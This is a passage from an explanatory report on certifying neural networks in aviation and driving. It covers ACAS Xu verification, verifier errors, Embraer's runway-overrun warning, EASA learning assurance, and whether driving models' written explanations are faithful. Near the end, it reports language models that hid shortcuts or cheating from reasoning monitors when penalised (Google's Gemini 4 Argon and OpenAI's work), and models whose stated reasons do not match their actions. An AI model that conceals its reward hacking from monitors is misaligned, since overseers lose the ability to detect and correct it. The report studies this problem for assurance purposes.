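All ten properties concern a single piece of advice, and good advice at one moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. Property 3, for example, covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A turn started then would be too late, and the property does not cover the network's earlier advice.

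In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used closed-loop verification, which analyses the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed all advice immediately and exactly, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

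Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks can receive only a finite number of different inputs.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. The coarsest grid gave about 1.27 million.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
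4. Repeat this second by second. If no earlier positions remain, the collision cannot happen. If the trail leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, the networks can steer an aircraft from a safe start into a collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network's advice turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder went from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

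Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the same number as in the original evaluation. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

They did prove safety under narrower conditions. No collision was possible if the aircraft receiving the advice flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and applies only to the system with rounded inputs. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

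Bak and Tran suggest that developers could build the rounding into the product. A network that receives only rounded inputs behaves like a large table, so engineers can verify a network of any size or design by running it on every possible input. The rounding usually makes control slightly worse, and the method is practical only for systems with few inputs.

The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their work does not establish whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters. A system that causes a few collisions may still prevent many more. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by their net effect on collisions, which can hide cases like the turn back into the intruder's path.

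Closed-loop proofs, which cover a controller together with the motion of the system it steers, remain limited to small systems. The 2026 competition included 12 such checks, each covering every state within set bounds. Three tools settled all 12, but the systems had only two to six state variables.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat the numbers in a network as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Two processors that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs. If a proof shows that an output is only just within a limit, the real output on the aircraft may be outside it.

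Verifiers also round their own calculations. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic and measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. They acknowledge that these measurements increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

This problem arose in the 2025 contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 the organisers checked all counterexamples in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that this environment also rounds numbers, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

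These errors are small. The organisers allowed for differences of a millionth in 2025 and a ten-thousandth in 2026, so rounding is mainly a risk for properties that hold by a very narrow margin. Engineers can require a wider margin or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it does this on ordinary processors.

Bugs in the verifiers are a more serious concern. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a required counterexample. They counted one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. They may have missed some errors, because they usually don't know the right answers in advance and discover that a reported proof is wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.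 They want every tool to eventually output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check, which would also suit an authority that has no reason to trust the verifier.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the 2026 competition, or 94%. Some of the checks were on three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much working life an aircraft component has left, with up to 262,000 parameters each. One kind of property requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 checks on these networks. Collins has also worked with EASA on how formal methods could support learning assurance.

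The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. That size makes verifiers look more powerful than they are, because the properties checked on image networks usually cover very small changes. Some of the checks on that network allowed only one pixel to change. Another set of checks covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, while the robot policies that failed in simulation faced camera movements of tens of degrees.

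Verification also becomes harder as network designs become more complex. One set of checks used two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They were kept small, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because transformers are hard to verify. By comparison, the robot policy UniVLA has 7.5 billion parameters.

Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way, which had to give the same answer when every pixel value changed by up to 3% of its range. One classifier labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under every such change for only 35% of the images. The best tool settled 38 of 60 difficult checks drawn from these and similar classifiers.

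### Properties that nobody can write down

The argument for provable safety is that tests always leave gaps and nobody can inspect a large network by hand. For this reason, Katz and colleagues see an urgent need for formal guarantees, and Ladner and colleagues call such guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical uses. The ACAS Xu work supports this argument. Proofs covered whole regions of inputs, and failed proofs produced specific collisions that developers could study and fix. Checks that once took hours now take less than two minutes. Developers can also choose designs whose properties are easier to prove, for example by rounding the inputs. Proving even one property rules out one kind of failure.

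The main objection is that a proof's value depends on the property it proves. An engineer can write "intruder close and ahead" as ranges for five numbers, but nobody can do the same for "a pedestrian in this image", which is also why developers cannot write DO-178C's detailed requirements for such a network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that formal verification faces "severe scalability and specification challenges" when applied directly to large models. Faster verifiers help with scalability but not with specification.

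Researchers often use local robustness as a substitute. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's output. This proof is useful, but it does not cover a photograph of a different pedestrian at dusk.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one set of checks in the 2026 competition, this generator drew a vehicle from five numbers, one setting its distance and four controlling the surroundings, and the network being checked had to estimate the distance from the picture. This turns a property of images into a property of five numbers, and the best tools settled 20 of the 21 checks. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw. Someone still has to show that these include what a real camera will see, which is the same problem as showing that a test set is representative.

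Writing the specification was difficult even for ACAS Xu, as property 2 showed. No system can meet the obvious requirement that the aircraft never collide, because a faster intruder could deliberately steer into the other aircraft. Engineers therefore have to decide which intruders the system must handle, and they cannot use a proof to check whether they decided correctly.

Advocates of proof could reply that most of these difficulties concern perception, and that much of a system can be specified without describing pixels. Zheng and colleagues propose using networks to turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, and applying formal proof to the parts of the system that use this description. Engineers could then prove, for instance, that a car brakes for every pedestrian in the description, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian the network had missed.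 Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors will carry over into the description, so they also want a monitor that can hand control to a verified fallback while the system is running.

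## How Embraer's runway-overrun warning was certified with a neural network

Perception is much less of a problem when a network uses measurements the aircraft already takes instead of images. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer has won approval for such a system on its E2 airliners. The Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway, and small neural networks do part of the calculation. Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, wrote a special legal requirement for the networks in December 2025. EASA approved the warning system in July 2026.

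### What the system calculates

Runway overruns are among the most common accidents in commercial aviation. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* lists the usual causes as excessive speed, contaminated runways, tailwinds and unstable approaches. Crews traditionally calculate the landing distance before they arrive, using the weather and runway condition reported at the time. Embraer's warning system, ROAAS, repeats the calculation throughout the final approach, so it can account for a tailwind that picked up two minutes ago.

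Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based". The brakes, the air and the reversers have to absorb the aircraft's energy of motion, which grows with the square of its speed. If an aircraft touches down at speed v and slows at a constant rate a, it stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

At 130 knots (67 metres per second) and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 1,120 metres. Ten more knots add about 180 metres. A slippery runway that halves the deceleration doubles the distance. Each second the aircraft floats before touchdown uses about another 67 metres of runway. Real deceleration varies with weight, air density, braking and reverse thrust, so a usable calculation needs many more inputs than this formula.

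Before touchdown, the system has to predict both where the aircraft will land and how well it will slow down. After touchdown, only the stopping distance remains uncertain. An alert before touchdown gives the crew time to abandon the landing and climb away. If the alert comes on the ground, the crew usually brakes harder and uses more reverse thrust.

Regulators want this function whatever technology provides it. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* requires it on new designs of large aeroplane. The UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* extends the requirement to existing designs, covering every large commercial aeroplane whose first individual certificate of airworthiness dates from 1 January 2026 or later. The British rule sets a clear top-level requirement for an alert, in flight and on the ground, when the aeroplane is at risk of not stopping in the distance available,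 and it leaves the method to the manufacturer. Airbus introduced a comparable system on the A380 in 2009, so Embraer did not need machine learning to provide this function.

### Why Embraer used small frozen networks

According to ANAC, Embraer chose "frozen" multi-layer perceptrons because they calculate quickly and accurately while using little memory and processing power. A multi-layer perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The ACAS Xu networks have the same basic design, and their developers also wanted to save memory.

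A hypothetical example shows how much memory a neural network can save. Suppose the landing distance depends on eight quantities, and engineers store the answer for every combination of ten values of each. The table has 100 million entries and takes up about 400 megabytes. A perceptron with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,377 parameters, which fit into about 5.5 kilobytes. It also performs the same 1,312 multiplications every time, so engineers can easily work out how long an answer will take. They would still have to test whether so small a network is accurate enough.

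Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, give two reasons for using machine learning in aircraft. It can solve some problems that conventional engineering can't, such as seeing through fog, and it can solve others more efficiently than conventional methods. Calculating landing distance is a problem of the second kind, which makes certification far easier. Engineers can calculate the distance by slower methods, check those methods against flight tests, and measure how far the network's results differ from theirs.

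### Why it only warns

ANAC describes the system as "AI – Level 1", which means that it warns the pilot but does not intervene in the controls. The AI levels reflect how people and machines share the work. In EASA's version, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation, which acts with little or no human supervision. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which reflect how much harm a failure could do, so a Level 1 system could in principle need a high assurance level if a misleading warning could cause a crash.

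The limit changes the consequences of an error. If ROAAS misses a dangerous landing, the crew is no worse off than without the system, unless the pilots have come to rely on it. A false alert creates a new hazard because it may lead the crew to abandon a good landing or brake harder than necessary. Crews that get repeated false alerts also learn to ignore real ones.

A network that is right 99.9% of the time would make a poor warning system, because false alerts can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one landing in 100,000 is heading for an overrun and the system gives a false alert on one landing in 1,000. Over 100,000 landings, crews would hear about 100 false alerts and at most one real one.

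### Approval in Brazil and Europe

ANAC was examining the system well before it wrote any rule about AI. ANAC's *Operational Suitability Data (OSD)*, a report on what flight crews need to know and train for, lists ROAAS on the E2 (Embraer's name for the ERJ 190-300/-400) under September 2024. Fifteen months later, in Resolution 784 of 11 December 2025, ANAC approved a Special Condition for the use of AI and machine learning in ROAAS on the E2 and the EMB-550 business jet (ANAC, 2025).

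An authority writes a Special Condition when a design has a novel feature that the general rules do not cover. The E2 already had several. EASA (2024) reproduces one that requires Embraer to protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, identify and assess the threats, and keep the protection effective through later design changes. It is half a page long and specifies the required results, while separate industry standards supply the method.

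The resolution containing ANAC's AI condition covers only one function on two aircraft types, though ANAC presented the condition on 29 December as a framework for regulating AI in aircraft. Another manufacturer using a different network would need its own condition, though ANAC would presumably start from this one. Neither the announcement nor ANAC's newsletter lists the evidence Embraer had to provide. They say that the networks are frozen and that the system only gives warnings, but not how large an error ANAC accepted or which assurance level it assigned.

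Brazilian certification for the E2 followed in 2026, according to Air Data News. Embraer announced EASA's approval on 17 July. The approval covers both E2 models and is also valid in the many countries that recognise EASA's certificates (de Vries, 2026, *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*).

It is less clear whether EASA specifically examined the system's use of neural networks. *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) mentions "predictive algorithms" and algorithms developed by Embraer, but no neural network. EASA's 2024 list of conditions for the ERJ 190 contains nothing on machine learning, but it predates the approval and is explicitly not exhaustive. There are signs that EASA did apply special conditions. The agency has said it already uses them to apply its AI guidance to certification projects, and *EASA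 Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first application. Neither source links this to Embraer.

Approving a system includes approving its software, so if the European version contains the networks that ANAC described, EASA has allowed them into service. It is unclear on what basis EASA did so. It may have set its own condition for the networks, or it may have relied largely on ANAC's findings, as an agreement between the EU and Brazil allows for many design approvals. It is therefore too early to call the E2 proof that EASA's full method for neural networks works in practice.

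The FAA may have accepted a similar system. AVweb's *Praetor 600E Receives Triple Certification* reports that ANAC, the FAA and EASA have all certified the 600E, an updated Embraer business jet. The Praetor 600 is the commercial name of the EMB-550, the other type covered by the Brazilian condition, and the new version has a ROAAS. But a certificate for a whole aircraft is weak evidence of how each authority treated one component.

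### Learning assurance for a landing-distance network

EASA's method is more accessible than its decision on the E2. EASA sets out the method in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 283-page concept paper. The method centres on learning assurance, the planned checks that replace tracing requirements to code.

Engineers often draw conventional software development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from small tests to tests of the whole system. EASA's process is shaped like a W because developers build a learned component twice, first as a trained model on their own computers and then as software on the aircraft. They check the trained model at the middle peak of the W, before converting it, and check the onboard version on the final upstroke. The following example applies the process to an imaginary landing-distance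 network. Its figures are invented and do not describe Embraer's evidence.

#### Requirements and operating domain

The team derives the network's requirements from the aircraft's. Suppose the system may give a false alert on no more than one landing in 100,000. It recalculates ten times a second during the last minute, or 600 times per landing. If errors were independent, no more than about one calculation in 60 million could cause a false alert. In practice, consecutive inputs are nearly identical, so errors come in runs. The team might require several overrun predictions in a row before the alert sounds, which would filter out brief sensor noise but not the errors of a network that is consistently wrong about a certain kind of landing.

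The team next defines the operational design domain. EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the narrower description that the learned component needs. "Landings on paved runways" may be enough to describe the system's conditions, but for the network the team has to give ranges for weight, speed, wind, temperature, airport altitude and runway condition, and say which combinations can occur. For example, a runway at 40°C will not be icy.

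Defining the domain is laborious even for a well-studied function. Werner and colleagues devised a procedure for doing so and applied it to PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting domain was more detailed than those in earlier descriptions of the same use. This detail is useful because the aircraft can check its inputs against the specified ranges and, if one is outside its range, switch the warning off and send the crew a message.

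#### Data

The data must cover the whole domain and be labelled accurately. Recorded flights will not provide that coverage. Suppose a heavy aircraft, a high airport, a strong tailwind and a slippery runway each occur independently on one landing in 20. All four would occur together on one landing in 160,000, so a million recorded landings would contain about six examples of the case in which a warning matters most.

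The team will therefore generate most of its examples with a computer model of the aircraft's performance. This solves the shortage, but the network will learn any mistake in the model. The team needs real landings to check the model, especially in the conditions where its predictions are least certain. It must also keep a separate test set out of training.

Checking that the data are complete is much easier here than with photographs, because the team can list the regions of the domain and count the examples in each.

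#### Training

Squared error, the usual measure of error in training, is a bad choice here because it treats an estimate that is 200 metres too long the same as one that is 200 metres too short. An overestimate may cause a false alert, while an underestimate may suppress a real one. The team can penalise underestimates more heavily, but this will produce more false alerts, so they have to base the choice on the requirements.

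The developers also record the data version, the settings, the software and the random seed so they can reproduce the model. The record must identify one particular model, because D'Amour and colleagues showed with their classifiers how much models from the same training process can differ.

#### Generalisation and robustness

The developers must then show that the trained model works on cases not used in training. For a landing-distance network, they can generate as many test cases as they like. If the network stays within the permitted error in all of three million random cases, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds that error less than once in a million cases generated the same way.

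The result covers only how closely the network matches the performance model, not whether the aircraft will stop where the model predicts. If the airport reports a wet runway but the surface is covered in slush, even a perfect network or a perfect table will give the wrong distance. Learning assurance cannot remove that error, which is common to all overrun warnings.

To test robustness, the team checks how the network responds to small input errors and to values at the edges of the domain. The simple physics formula again provides a standard, since in it one extra knot at 130 knots adds about 17 metres. If one extra knot changes the network's estimate by 200 metres, something is wrong, even if the average error is tiny. The team can also require that more tailwind never shortens the estimated distance. Because the network has so few inputs, formal verification can often prove this kind of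 property for the entire domain.

#### The model on board

Engineers may reduce the precision of a network's numbers to fit it onto a small processor. If they store a distance between 0 and 4,000 metres in eight bits, only 256 values are available, about 16 metres apart, so rounding the output alone can cause an error of about 8 metres. Rounding the weights adds more error. The engineers therefore set a tolerance, run the same test cases on the aircraft's hardware and compare the results with the trained model's. They also measure memory use and response time.

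The program that carries out the multiplications is ordinary software, so DO-178C's usual requirements for tracing and testing apply to it. Finally, the team tests the complete system against the original requirements. EASA's guidance adds explainability, which for a simple alert may mean little more than showing the crew why it sounded.

### Collins's cruise adviser and the FAA's objection

The FAA has approached the subject with a more modest function, Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser, which it assessed at level D through an Issue Paper. An Issue Paper records an unusual certification question for one project, the positions of the applicant and the agency, and what they agree on. Like a Special Condition, it settles one case without creating a general rule.

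Leaving the decision to the pilot is a weaker safeguard for ROAAS than for the adviser, although both are small networks whose output goes to a pilot who decides what to do. A pilot has minutes to consider a new cruising altitude and can compare it with the flight plan, but one who hears an overrun alert just above the runway has only a few seconds and no time to check the calculation.

During this work the FAA objected that a well-run development process is no substitute for evidence about the finished model. The agency's rules for ordinary software depend heavily on process, but there each step leaves something that an auditor can inspect, such as a requirement or a line of code, and the finished program consists of those pieces. A training plan does not determine the finished network in this way.

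Learning assurance withstands the objection because it includes tests of the trained model and of the onboard version. But an applicant cannot show that a network is sound just by documenting its data set and training well. For the landing-distance network, the measurements of error, sensitivity and agreement with the onboard version should count most. The records of data and training mainly help in judging how far to trust those measurements. The FAA-sponsored work by Paul and colleagues on the runway-alignment system takes a similar approach, organising its argument around properties that the product must have.

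### The ceiling at level C

EASA initially excluded learned components from levels A and B. The draft joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International (ED-324/ARP6983) has the same limit. Until it is final, applicants have to agree terms with the authorities case by case.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans another proposal to apply them to individual fields of aviation. Until then, the concept papers bind an applicant only through a mechanism such as a Special Condition.

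In June 2026, EASA also issued draft guidance on reinforcement learning and advanced automation. This is a step towards learned controllers, which will need different evidence from the landing-distance network. That network learns from a fixed set of examples that an auditor can examine. In reinforcement learning, the agent creates its own examples by acting, usually in a simulator, so the auditor also has to examine the simulator and the reward. Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent showed.

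Most of the applications being considered are harder to certify than ROAAS, even without reinforcement learning. EASA slides from November 2025, published by the UN's aviation agency ICAO, list visual detection of other aircraft, visual landing, and detection of obstacles where a drone is to deliver a parcel. These applications depend on cameras, so their developers have no formula like the one that makes a landing-distance network easy to check.

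### From a warning to a controller

The argument for starting with warnings is partly sensible, because approving one shows that an authority can deal with a neural network as a component. Much of the work of defining the network's domain, fixing its version and putting it into an airliner would carry over to later uses. If Embraer wanted the same networks to operate the brakes, it could reuse its data, its performance model and its comparison between the trained and onboard versions. The agencies would also have some years of service records.

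The error rate permitted for a warning system would not carry over to a network that controls braking. Suppose a network makes a serious error on one landing in 1,000, and one landing in 100,000 is heading for an overrun. If the two are independent, a warning system using this network misses a dangerous landing about once in 100 million landings, and that aircraft would have been in danger without the system too. If the same network instead decides how hard to brake on every landing, it makes a serious error once in 1,000 landings. Some of those errors would be harmless, but there are 100,000 times as many chances for harm.

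This calculation assumes independence, which favors the warning. Networks tend to fail in unusual conditions, which is also when landings go wrong, and crews may become less careful once they trust the system. At a miss rate of 1%, however, crews would have to get into a hundred times as many dangerous landings before the system did net harm, assuming they responded correctly to every alert. Because a warning can do a lot of good even with a mediocre network, it is reasonable to approve one but not to infer much from the approval.

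A controller also changes its own future inputs. If a network brakes too gently for half a second, the aircraft is moving faster and is further along the runway when the network calculates its next command. A half-second error by the warning network changes neither the aircraft's motion nor the next calculation. The ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found arose from sequences of outputs, each affecting the next input. Learning assurance for a controller would need evidence about whole landings as well as individual outputs.

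ROAAS can switch itself off when an input falls outside its domain, and the crew can land without it. If a network that controls the brakes switches itself off, something else has to keep braking the aircraft. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) considers it impossible, for now, to prescribe how to resolve AI's verification problems "without architectural mitigation", meaning a surrounding design that limits the harm a faulty component can do. The pilot provides that protection in ROAAS, but a learned controller would need a substitute that reacts as fast as the network does.

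## Driving models that explain themselves, and whether explanations count as safety evidence

Engineers can check a landing-distance network against physics, but they have no formula for how a car should respond to its camera images. They could instead try to find out how a driving network reached its output. Some driving models now write a short explanation of each path they plan. If these explanations accurately describe how the model chose the path, they could supply evidence that test scores cannot.

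### What an explanation could do for certification

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, about how an AI application produces its results. Under its guidance, developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need detail about how the model works, while pilots, air traffic controllers and other users need only information that helps them work with it.

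An explanation could reveal a fault to developers and authorities before they approve a system. An accurate explanation of the CoinRun agent's behavior would have shown that it was heading for the end of the level rather than for the coin, without anyone having to move the coin. An explanation could also show that a model uses the right cue, for instance that a car brakes for the pedestrian and not for the painted crossing where pedestrians usually appear.

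Users who have time to read explanations could rely on them to decide when to overrule a system, but someone supervising a car that replans several times a second does not have that time.

After a crash, investigators want to know why the system acted as it did. EASA asks for recordings that let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, kept on crash-resistant memory if the system is airborne. It asks for this only for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, though a model's opacity also makes fault harder to prove in court. Even if the model never explains itself, investigators can rerun the recorded inputs through a frozen model, change one detail and see whether the output changes.

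EASA also distinguishes explanations of a single output from explanations of the whole model, and this distinction matters most for certification. Even a perfect explanation of one output covers only a situation in which somebody ran the model, so supporting a claim about untested situations requires an explanation of the whole model. EASA treats neither kind as a substitute for learning assurance, which it considers a prerequisite for explainability.

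### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a family of open driving models called Alpamayo, which NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes as a basis for robotaxis and other driverless vehicles. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company's paper on an early version, explains how the model works:

1. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion.
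2. It writes a short text, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. The text names a driving decision and its causes, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. These define the path for the next six seconds or so.

The whole process took 99 milliseconds on an NVIDIA workstation processor, including 70 milliseconds to write the text. Because the path starts from random numbers, investigators would need those numbers as well as the camera recordings to reproduce it.

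According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to everything the vision-language model has stored, including its processed images. The path can therefore depend on the written reason, but it can also depend on the images alone.

NVIDIA taught the model to write reasons using 700,000 labelled video segments. Human labellers first watched the two seconds before a driving decision and noted what might matter. They then saw what the driver did and wrote a reason based only on those earlier observations. Language models such as GPT-5 produced labels at scale in a similar way. This procedure prevents reasons based on events that had not happened yet. But the labels give an observer's view of why a human driver acted, so a network that imitates them learns to write plausible reasons for driving decisions. This stage of training does not require the text to describe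 the network's own computation.

Learning to write reasons improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11% of cases instead of 17%. These results do not prove that the text guides the car, because practice in describing scenes could improve a network's perception even if its text had no influence on the path.

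### Rewarding agreement between words and driving

After this training, the text and the path often disagreed. In one example, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with several rewards.

For the reasoning reward, a large language model compares the text with a reference label and grades it from 0 to 5. For the agreement reward, a program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended actions from the text. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either differs or the program cannot interpret the text. A further reward penalises unsafe paths. The table shows the results for a version with half a billion parameters.

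| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement score | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The reasoning reward alone made the explanations much better, but they matched the driving less often. An authority that read only the explanations would have thought the model had improved greatly. The agreement reward fixed most of the mismatch and also made the paths more accurate. Reducing close encounters to 3.7% required a separate safety reward, which slightly lowered both the reasoning grade and the agreement score.

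The agreement check tests whether the action described in the text matches the path, but not whether the stated reason is the real one. If the text gives a pedestrian as the reason for braking but the network responded to a red light, the two still agree. They can also agree simply because both come from the same images.

Google reports a related problem with a language model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). It accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes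 a similar effect at OpenAI, where a model under strong pressure not to write about cheating learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. NVIDIA's reasoning reward favours good explanations instead of punishing admissions, but rewards and penalties both push the text towards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it matches the model's behaviour.

GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports that the models are underpinned by Halos, NVIDIA's safety system for automated vehicles. Halos is a separate system, but it isn't fully independent of the models, because NVIDIA says that Halos's safety validation also uses the reasons the models write. If those reasons are inaccurate, that part of the validation will be inaccurate too.

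The newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA says the model's written reasons help developers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. This would be very useful if those reasons matched the reasoning that led to the model's chosen path. But the model also has a labelling mode, in which it normally receives a path that a car has already driven and writes a reason for it. A model that can write a plausible reason for someone else's driving could do the same for its own, so plausibility is weak evidence that the reason is true.

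### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful when it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. If a car stops because its network mistakes a poster for a pedestrian, the explanation "stopping for a pedestrian" is faithful even though there is no pedestrian, and it is useful to the engineers who have to fix the error.

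Researchers discovered early on that convincing explanations could be unfaithful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, and EASA's guidance mentions such maps as one possible method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Maps that explained the network should have changed completely. Some did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed. They resembled the output of a simple edge detector and looked convincing because they traced the object's outline. A map that fails this check cannot explain what the network learned, though one that passes may still be wrong.

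Language models have similar problems. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which biased prompts changed models' answers without a corresponding change in their written reasoning.

For driving models, the most direct test is to rewrite the explanation and see whether the car's path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the images the same and edited the model's own text, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" or inserting a decision from another scene. Because any change of wording can shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

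effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after paraphrasing

If a reversed decision moved the path by 50 centimetres and a paraphrase moved it by 40 (invented figures), only 10 centimetres would count as an effect of meaning. The researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. Changing the meaning had a small effect by comparison, in every model family and on both driving datasets. In a second test, they digitally removed the object a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and had the model produce a new text and path. They concluded from the two tests that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

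Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect can be small by comparison and still matter on the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a different conclusion about one of the same models. In VLADriveBench tests that altered driving models' reasoning in the CARLA simulator, the reasoning influenced the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. The tests classified actions as accelerating, maintaining speed or decelerating. Both results may hold if the text can change which category of action a model chooses while the images determine most of its path. But an authority could not yet rely on either result alone.

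It is also unclear how closely a driving model should follow its written reasoning. One of the edits that Manalu and colleagues describe replaces a decision to stop for a pedestrian with the statement that the path is clear. A car that followed the edited text might hit the pedestrian, even though its explanation would be faithful. A car that stopped anyway would be safer, but its text would be poor evidence of why it stopped. Letting the planned path depend directly on the images protects the car against bad reasoning but makes the reasoning less informative.

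*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what affects the car. In a typical scene, a green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting their paths. With only 13 models, this lack of correlation is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether any particular explanation was faithful. But it is a good reason not to accept a model's fluent answers about a scene as evidence that it will drive well there.

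*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can judge by observing a model's text and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the text to be part of the process that causes the action. Researchers can verify mechanistic faithfulness only by changing the text in controlled ways, and the paper considers it generally impractical to train for directly. NVIDIA's agreement reward therefore targets something easier to measure, although a certifier would ideally want to know whether the text helped cause the action.

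### Whether approval should require understanding

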